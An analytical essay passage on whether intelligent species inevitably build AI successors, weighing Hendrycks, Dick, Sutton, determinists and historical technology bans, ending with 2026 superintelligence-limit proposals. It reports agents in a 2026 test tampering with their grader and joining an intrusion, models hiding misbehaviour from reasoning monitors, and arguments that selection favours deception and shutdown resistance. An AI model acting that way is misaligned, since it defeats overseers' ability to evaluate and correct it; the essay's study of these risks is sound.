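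In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, updates the story. A company has an AI write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a good year, managers tell it only to produce a new campaign. Checking its work costs money and rarely finds problems, so they check less, and later they give it a bank account and the power to hire. A rival firm tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, instead of telling it to obey the law, and that AI does better because it has more options. Control passes to the AIs through decisions that each save somebody money, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

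In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) proposed a general law he calls the Intelligence Principle. He argues that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driver of cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". A society that fails to improve its intelligence when it could puts itself at risk, in his view. Dick concluded that a civilisation that survives more than about a thousand years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become "postbiological", meaning that its leading minds are artificial. Since the biological phase lasts thousands of years and the artificial one could last billions, he estimated that only one civilisation in a million is still biological.

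That ratio stays high even if few species reach the artificial phase. If only one in a thousand did, but the artificial phase lasted a billion years and the biological one a thousand, artificial civilisations would still outnumber biological ones by a thousand to one at any given moment. The weak assumption is the billion years, for which Dick has no evidence beyond the age of the stars.

Dick also has little evidence for the principle itself. He admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from current trends on Earth. Selective breeding is a counterexample. People have known for thousands of years how to breed animals for chosen traits and could have tried to breed more intelligent humans the same way. Societies have almost never attempted it, and the eugenics movements of the twentieth century ended in disgrace. One reply is that breeding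 humans takes generations to bring a return, while a better AI brings one within months. That is probably right, but it means that societies improve intelligence when doing so is quick and profitable, which is a much weaker law than Dick's.

The builder also gains from each improvement until the last, when it loses its position. A species that saw this coming would want to stop one step short, but it would have to know which step was the last.

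### Nobody can stop everybody else

Suppose *N* actors could each build a successor, and each does so with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody builds one is (1−p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1−p)^N.

If 50 actors each have an independent 5% chance of building a successor, the chance that at least one does is 92%, even though each will probably refrain. To keep the total below 10%, each actor's chance would have to be about 0.2%. The actor that builds is also likely to be the one least worried about the danger, so the whole group takes the risk that its most optimistic member was willing to take.

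However, real actors are not independent, because they read the same research, depend on the same few suppliers, see the same accidents on the news and can sign the same treaties. In all four cases below, each actor has an average chance of 5%.

| How the 50 decisions are related | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 92% |
| Half the time a shared obstacle stops everyone; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 50% |
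| Nine times in ten a shared obstacle stops everyone; otherwise each has a 50% chance | 10% |
| All 50 always decide alike | 5% |

With the same level of reluctance in each actor, the building of a successor could be nearly certain or unlikely, depending on whether the actors share an obstacle, such as a treaty, a scarce component or a problem that no research team can solve.

If only five organisations can afford to build a successor, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given decade, the chance that at least one succeeds that decade is 23%. Over a century, that makes 50 chances, and the probability is again 92%. As in the hazard model, a species can avoid ever building a successor only if the chance per decade falls quickly and stays low.

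Competition also changes *p*. Some actors would rather nobody built a successor, but will build one if they expect a rival to. A race raises all their chances of building one together, and an agreement they trusted could lower them together. Hendrycks concedes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competitive struggles he fears. In his first step, Sutton in effect claims that no such coordination will appear. That describes the present world well, but his argument needs it to stay true until someone builds a successor, and he gave no reason why it should.

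In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman wrote that the joining of humans and machines "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless physics forbids them. He also asked for worldwide coordination, which is consistent with that claim only if the coordination is meant to steer the change rather than prevent it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that limits strict enough to work would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. This is a reason not to want to stop everyone, but it doesn't prove that stopping everyone is impossible.

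### The result displaces its makers

In the interview Sutton simply asserted that power flows to the most intelligent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that when he presented similar views in Toronto, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to equating intelligence with dominance, which he considered a patriarchal way of seeing the world. He has a point about differences within one species, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. But a difference in intelligence between species can give one power over the other. Whether gorillas survive now depends on what humans decide, and that didn't require humans to have any particular wish to dominate them.

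Hendrycks proposes natural selection as the mechanism. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it: individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies make many different ones, build new models from old ones, and copy whatever sells. Selection then favours any trait that helps a system spread, which may include deceiving people and resisting shutdown. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because of how they behave, without implying bad intentions. A liver fluke is selfish in the same sense when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

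Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions but aren't trying to take over. Those conditions are a minimum, and processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. In standard biological evolution, small blind variations pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow freely from rivals and choose the traits they want, so the process looks more like domestication. Market competition alone doesn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

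*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a drive to dominate belongs to creatures that had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for usefulness, so AI is more likely to err by flattering and submitting to people than by trying to dominate them.

The events of 2026 cast doubt on this reassurance, because breeders can only select for what they can measure. Lo and Zhao describe how, in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined the intrusion. They also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. Hendrycks had predicted this kind of behaviour when he wrote that a product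 can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. None of this shows that AIs want power, but it does show that breeders don't always get the traits they try to select for.

Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AIs were to "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for survival. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects. When Boudry criticised them for exaggerating how close ecosystem scenarios are, they replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against so serious a threat. The two sides largely agree about what the danger is, but disagree about how near it is.

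Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to be well treated, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The economists Lo and Zhao built a model to test this idea. Its key assumption is that copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. If humans then prefer to restore the AIs that helped them, helping humans acts as insurance against such failures.

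In an invented example, a selfish copy leaves 2 descendants in a normal year and a helpful one leaves 1.5. One year in ten, a shared failure wipes out every copy, and humans restore only the helpful ones. An entirely selfish lineage grows fastest until its first failure and then disappears. Long-run growth is highest when 40% of the copies are helpful. But if selfish copies can rebuild at least about 31% of their number themselves after a failure, long-run growth is highest with no helpful copies.

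Lo and Zhao find thresholds of this kind in general. AI's dependence on humans is not enough to favour helpfulness, because if people restore helpful and selfish systems alike, the selfish ones are at no disadvantage. Telling them apart takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. As AI systems multiply, people also have less capacity to restore each one. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humans to survive.

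Moravec had named the same turning point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that a new "genetic takeover" would be complete once machines could handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement. So people who disagree about almost everything else make displacement depend on roughly the same condition, that the machines can do without us. Being smarter than their makers is not enough. But a species that keeps taking the next profitable step has a strong reason to make its machines self-sufficient, because repairing them by hand is expensive.

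### Would other species do the same?

Nearly all of this reasoning comes from human economies, but Marshall Brain extends it to every technologically sophisticated biological species in *The Second Intelligent Species*. He claims that each one creates an artificial consciousness, which improves rapidly and makes its creators irrelevant. In his account, these minds all work out the same morality by logic, stabilise their planets, complete their knowledge of the universe and then go quiet. His evidence that they go quiet is that we see no aliens, although he thinks there must be billions of civilisations.

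We would also see no aliens if nobody had ever built such a mind. The many-actors formula raises a second problem. Suppose two billion successor civilisations each had a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing to spread across space. If they chose independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. Brain avoids this by assuming that they are all identical and so always choose alike. His explanation of the quiet sky therefore conflicts with the usual argument that successors are inevitable, which depends on actors choosing independently.

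Three imaginary species show how much the general claim owes to human circumstances.

**A solitary intelligence.** A single mind that covered its whole planet would have no rivals, so competition would give it no reason to build a successor. It could also improve itself, which is growth rather than succession. It would face a choice that Sutton described in his interview, between using extra computing power to enlarge itself and using it to send out a copy that learns something and reports back. He warned that the copy could come home with viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". A solitary mind would have that reason for caution and no rivals to hurry it. It might still make a successor by accident, or because it was dying.

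A hive with one will has billions of bodies but makes only one decision, so the formula gives a 5% chance that it builds a successor, rather than 92%. But if it does decide to build, no dissenters or regulators will oppose it. If the planet has fifty hives, each with its own will, they are in the same position as humans.

**An ocean species without fire.** An ocean species would have no furnaces, and without them it is hard to see how it could make metal tools, let alone computers. It might be as clever as we are and never come close to building an artificial mind. It could perhaps breed a cleverer animal, or cleverer members of its own species, but that would take many generations of sustained effort with few results along the way.

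These cases are not equally likely. Natural selection works on populations of competing individuals, so solitary minds are probably rare and rivalry common. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect evolved aliens to share some of our selfishness and hunger for power. The ocean species is harder to dismiss, since intelligence does not require metal. Dick and Brain both avoid this case by discussing technological civilisations, and Dick starts counting from the electronic computer, by which time a species has already done much of the work of building a successor. The remaining claim is that species with advanced technology and rival groups would be strongly tempted to build a successor, which falls well short of showing that every intelligent species must.

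### Surpassed, merged or replaced

"Succession" can also mean several different fates. In Moravec's 1994 talk, humans are surpassed but live well. By about 2050 robots do all the work, and humans live on pensions funded by taxes on fully automated companies. Only humans ever have the vote. Anyone who wants to become a superintelligence must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. There, these "Exes" and the runaway companies redesign themselves without limit, and anything that falls behind is likely to be eaten. Moravec relies heavily on the laws built into the Earth-bound companies, because he expects those laws to matter less and less to the companies that have left.

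A merger produces no separate successor. Altman thought it was probably the best case, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The alternative he saw was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", the small program that starts a bigger one, and then to fade away. He defined merging broadly, so it could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a merger would also end the human species. That depends on whether a person with a machine-assisted mind is still human, and the answer is surely different for a person with a pacemaker than for an uploaded brain scan.

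Biologists have a stricter idea of merging. Many large steps in evolution joined separate organisms into one, as when single cells formed bodies, and Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AI could merge in the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that human–AI combinations would count as new individuals only if they themselves varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation, so that selection acted on the combinations, which rules out a person with a phone.

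Only the third fate is replacement, in which the makers lose their role and perhaps their lives. The first four premises establish at most that a species will be surpassed. Sutton's conclusion explicitly includes augmented humans, so it also allows for a merger. Replacement requires the further claim that the new minds can manage without the old ones and have no reason to keep them.

### From "will" to "should"

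Butler thought the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time, and he ended his letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. However seriously he meant that demand, expecting an outcome is consistent with opposing it.

Successionists hold that AI should take over from humanity, or at least that people should welcome it. Some of them infer this directly from the forecast that it will happen. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* treats AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, bases the same inference on physics. One of its founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns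 it into more entropy, and that people should help this along. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him among others, and argues that such ideas spread because they let people who build AI feel heroic about something frightening.

Kulveit's explanation may be right, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. A commenter on his post pointed out that one could write much the same analysis of AI safety. A stronger objection is that getting from "it will happen" to "it should happen" requires a premise such as "whatever is inevitable is good", which hardly anyone believes. If the universe favoured a future that strongly, people also wouldn't need to help bring it about. Everybody dies eventually, but that doesn't justify murder. People put out forest fires, even though fires turn free energy into entropy very efficiently.

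If someone is bound to build a successor, nobody can prevent it permanently, so effort should go into influencing when it happens, who does it and what the successor is like. Sutton accepts much of this in his interview, where he says that succession could turn out well or badly and that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. But a change that happens whatever people want is not voluntary for those who refuse it, and he doesn't say what should happen to them.

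There are better arguments for succession that don't depend on the forecast. The AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised a symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", which *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. Forethought makes a more cautious case for handing over many decisions, because AIs that keep reflecting on ethics might choose better than we do, and because locking in the morals of the twenty-first century could be a terrible mistake. These are claims about value, and they depend on what the successors would be like. If Searle is right, a successor might have no inner life, however brilliant it seemed.

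Some people oppose succession whether or not the successors would be better than humans. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery writes that she wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and that she feels the same about humanity. She defends biological humans because they are hers, without claiming that they are uniquely valuable. *Alignment and succession* defends a similar right to protect one's own lineage, even if someone "proved" that something else was better. One reply was that people who run AI companies could claim the same right to their own goals. Loyalty to one's own kind gives most humans an excellent reason to resist replacement, but it won't persuade someone who is loyal to the machines.

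## Could an intelligent species refuse to build a successor?

Loyalty to their own kind gives most people a reason to refuse to build a successor, but refusal also has to be possible. Sutton and others expect any refusal to fail because nobody can stop everyone else from building one. This argument would look much weaker if people had often turned down powerful technologies within their reach. The most general form of the argument is technological determinism, the view that inventions arrive in a set order that human choices hardly affect. Opponents hold that people decide at least some of what they build, when, and in what form.

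### The case for a fixed path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the determinist case more bluntly than most in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can only delay it, they argue, and humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice for software engineers. They gain if readers believe that resistance is pointless, so there is good reason to check their evidence.

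Much of the evidence concerns inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. In a more recent example, Barnett and his co-authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

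These examples show that no single inventor matters much. Without Hall, the world would still have cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. The examples don't show what happens when people decide not to pursue a goal. They are also a biased sample, because a technology that everybody declined to develop would leave no rival patents to count.

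Comparing isolated societies is a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a professional army. This is strong evidence that farming societies tend to become alike, but much weaker evidence that their later technology does too. The Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled vehicles, though craftsmen in Mexico had put wheels on small clay animals. Industry, which a species needs before it can build artificial minds, arose only once.

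The essay argues that firms that replace workers completely will outgrow firms that only equip them, and that this applies to nearly every job. For example, a vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but somebody still has to be in the room. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no human cleaners. This argument explains well why companies want such machines, but it doesn't show that governments will always allow them.

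The essay supports that step with examples of failed bans. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, a policy that collapsed within five years. In all three cases, though, the technology already worked, and governments were trying to stop people from copying it. A machine that has not been invented has no design to smuggle, but a government that wants to prevent its invention has to decide what to forbid before anyone knows exactly how it will work.

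Barnett and colleagues admit two exceptions and account for both. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price. People have refrained from cloning humans, but a clone takes decades to grow up, so nobody gains a quick advantage by breaking the ban. This leaves a narrower claim than the one about the stream, namely that restraint fails when a technology offers large, immediate advantages and has no good substitute.

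Critics of determinism object to different parts of it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects only total determinism, and defends deliberately developing some technologies ahead of others. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose. People could have chosen a different kind of refrigerator, but kitchens would have had refrigerators either way. If successors are like refrigerators, people could influence what kind they get but couldn't avoid getting them. The LessWrong essay *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable, but considers the possibility that a few powerful people's decisions count for far more than everyone else's. In that case refusal would be possible in principle, but it would depend mostly on those few people.

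### How people come to think they know

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University ask why anyone feels sure where technology is heading. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong members of each camp are certain of their view, while weak members think in probabilities. Vinge is a strong transformationalist. Bostrom is a weak one, because he says a posthuman future depends on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and either condition might fail.

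Fisher and Severini then trace the strong camp's certainty to a tradition of forecasting that is older than computers. Henry Adams, who had proposed a law of acceleration, predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was surer the Singularity would happen than how it would happen. Fisher and Severini argue that more cautious writers inherited this confidence without noticing. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on surveys of experts instead of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and people who answer questions about when human-level AI will arrive mostly take the idea seriously already.

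The skeptics' forecasts have not been much better. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-shaped curves to many kinds of growth, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini conclude that three questions divide the camps, and that none has a scientific answer. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable. The second is how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and how much of the past should count as evidence. The third is whether innovations will keep outrunning bottlenecks. If they do, each innovation makes the next easier and growth explodes; otherwise progress stagnates. As evidence for bottlenecks, Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. Anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable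 has to answer all three questions in the way that supports this claim, and with certainty.

Some of their skeptical evidence is now out of date, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans. By November 2026, Amodei (2026) could write in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, but mathematicians who have watched machines settle famous problems are unlikely to dispute this. The first of the three questions is now close to settled as far as ability goes. The objection to certainty still stands, because even a well-supported forecast about AI does not establish what governments will permit.

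The best argument against inevitability is that believing somebody is bound to build very powerful AI can make it happen, because companies and states that believe it all want to be first. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project in the same way. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience, and he is the only scientist known to have done so.

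In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston describes an everyday version of this argument, in which enthusiasts warn that rivals such as Russia are already using AI and that resisting it is as hopeless as the hand weavers' fight against mechanical looms. The race is still real for the people in it. But because it depends on what they expect of each other, it could in principle end if those expectations changed, unlike a physical process such as a stream running downhill.

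### Four technologies that people held back

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, have looked for past cases in which people refused a technology. Their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines such a case as one in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms to others. It counts ethical objections and "risks the decisionmaker does not believe in" among those harms. The test is strict enough to exclude a country that gives up a weapon because the weapon doesn't work.

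President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The United States already had nuclear weapons, its planners doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield, and it did not want to advertise a cheap means of mass killing to poorer countries. The Soviet Union also signed, but soon set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the true size of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty has no inspectors, and a plant that grows bacteria for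 vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

Barnett and his co-authors choose nuclear weapons as the real test of restraint and don't discuss biological weapons. The result is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Five had tested one by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and nine have it now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Dozens of other countries could have built their own. Many of them relied on American protection, and American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan, so only part of this restraint was voluntary. Inspectors could also look for signs of a bomb programme, because making bomb fuel takes specialised plants and seismographs pick up tests.

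Human cloning became a realistic possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries banned reproductive cloning, and the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, which removed most doubt that cloning could work in primates. Nobody has shown that a human clone exists. But very few people want one, and a failed attempt would probably cause miscarriages or produce a sick child.

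Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to embryos' genes that later generations inherit, had more to offer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had kept the work from the public, although several foreign scientists knew about it. Other researchers condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by choosing among unedited embryos. Even so, by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

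| Technology | Who wanted it | How visible the work was | How long restraint has held | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Some armed forces, above all the Soviet Union's | Hardly visible | 54 years, on paper | A large secret programme for nearly two decades |
| Nuclear weapons | States with dangerous rivals | Plants fairly visible, tests very visible | 58 years, as a limit on spread | Four more countries |
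| Human reproductive cloning | Very few people | A birth would be easy to hide | 29 years | None confirmed |
| Heritable genome editing | Some researchers, parents and investors | Secret until its maker announced it | Since 2018 | Three children |

Restraint held best for the technology that hardly anybody wanted. Where states badly wanted one, restraint depended on seeing what others were doing, and it failed worst where they couldn't. None of the four cases clearly passes the AI Impacts test. Heritable editing comes closest, since some of the scientists who held back could have expected fame and money from it, but they could also have expected to be punished as He Jiankui was.

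Together, the four cases support the narrower claim that Barnett and his co-authors settled on, but only as a tendency. Nuclear weapons offer the largest immediate advantage of the four, yet about 180 countries do not have them.

Restraint on building a successor would have to meet a much harder standard than restraint on weapons. A world with nine nuclear powers is a partial success, because each can deter the others and nobody has yet destroyed civilisation. A single superintelligence might be enough to end human control, and then nobody could correct the mistake. A breach on the scale of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, would defeat a ban on successors.

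A successor should be easier to refuse than pollution in one respect. A polluter harms the neighbours and keeps the profit, but people who build a superintelligence that exterminates humanity die too, so anyone who thinks this likely has a selfish reason to stop. However, the most likely builder is still whoever worries least about extinction.

### Superintelligence in late 2026

By the end of 2026 nobody had agreed to refuse superintelligence, but people had proposed a good deal of restraint. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that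 every leading company should make the same commitment.

The November proposal includes no number, enforcer or penalty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier called for an international body able to slow development, but the proposal does not create one. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow.

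The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Under a limit, no company could build a model that scores below a set perplexity until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

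Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that the proposed measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

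Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure. They still think holding perplexity at its current level for a few months would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

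All these limits depend on outsiders being able to check whether companies keep to them. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. He does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus also mentioned one and a false statement there would carry legal risk. OpenAI's leaders also complain that they have to make safety decisions without knowing what their rivals are doing. Monitoring computing power would be of limited help. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

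Amodei's longer-term plan is a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work, and that he describes Anthropic's current measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He opposes a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. So one of the industry's main advocates of slowing down accepts the fourth premise of the inevitability argument, that nobody can stop everybody else, at least for now.

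Governments have promised less than the companies. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It does not limit capability. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI. A week before the signing, Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have been using the word in the same loose sense.

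International efforts are looser still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said both sides wanted "joint guardrails", and China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government announced a limit. The two countries do have a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't stop anyone from building AI.

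Two other attempts would be legally binding if they succeeded. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years, a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and a new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban would be permanent, but the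 bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

| Initiative in 2026 | Who has to do what, as of early December | How long it is meant to last |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | Nobody, unless Congress passes it | Permanently |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies have given their word on controls and audits | No stated end |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Signatories have given their word on testing and alerts | No stated end |
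| Nonprofits' lawsuit, 12 November | Nobody, unless the court orders a halt | Up to the court |
| US–China talks, September and November | No limit on either country | Not stated |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal, 30 November | Nobody | Each limit until safeguards catch up |
| Anthropic's own delays, 30 November | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses | Weeks or months |

### Delay and refusal

Apart from the Sanders–Casar bill, these measures would make the arrival of a successor slower or more orderly. They are compatible with the claim that every technological species eventually builds a successor, since an extra fifty years would not disprove it. A delay would not disprove Yudkowsky's argument either, because it includes no date.

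Delay is still worth having. It lowers the yearly chance that somebody builds a successor, and it leaves time to learn how to control one. Repeated delay can also amount to refusal, provided each generation renews the decision and the chance of failure keeps falling. The weak point is that we can't learn from history whether that chance would keep falling. A ban with a 5% chance of failing every year would last 29 years, as the one on cloning has, about 23% of the time, and a century about 0.6% of the time. The record on cloning is therefore consistent both with a ban that will last forever and with one that is likely to fail within a generation.

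Bomb fuel is nearly as hard to make as it was in the 1960s, but a ban on superintelligence can be expected to weaken because computing gets cheaper and training methods get better, so each year more people could break the ban at less cost. Enforcement would have to keep improving just to stop the yearly chance of a violation from rising. A ban in only one country would fall well short of a refusal by the whole species, which is presumably why the Sanders–Casar bill also makes it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere.

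The determinists' own account of nuclear power suggests a better hope. Governments could restrict it because other fuels did nearly the same job. If weaker, controllable AI could supply most of the medicines, discoveries and profits that people want from superintelligence, they would be less tempted to build it, and refusing might become ordinary regulation. Barnett and his co-authors would reply that firms with fully autonomous machines will always beat firms with mere tools. They are probably right about open competition, but a limit on all firms would remove that advantage. However, the best AI allowed under the limit would also be the best tool for building more powerful AI, so a better substitute would make the ban easier to break.

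## Has intelligence recurred on Earth, and have intelligent species coexisted?

Even if humanity never built a successor, another species might, provided evolution produces intelligence more than once. Teilhard asserted that it does, and Dan assumed it in 1999. Earth is the only planet where anyone can check, and here evolution has produced clever animals many times but a technological civilisation only once.

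### Clever animals with separate histories

Biologists call it convergence when lineages evolve the same trait independently, as birds and bats did with wings. Intelligence is convergent only if the common ancestor of intelligent animals was not itself intelligent.

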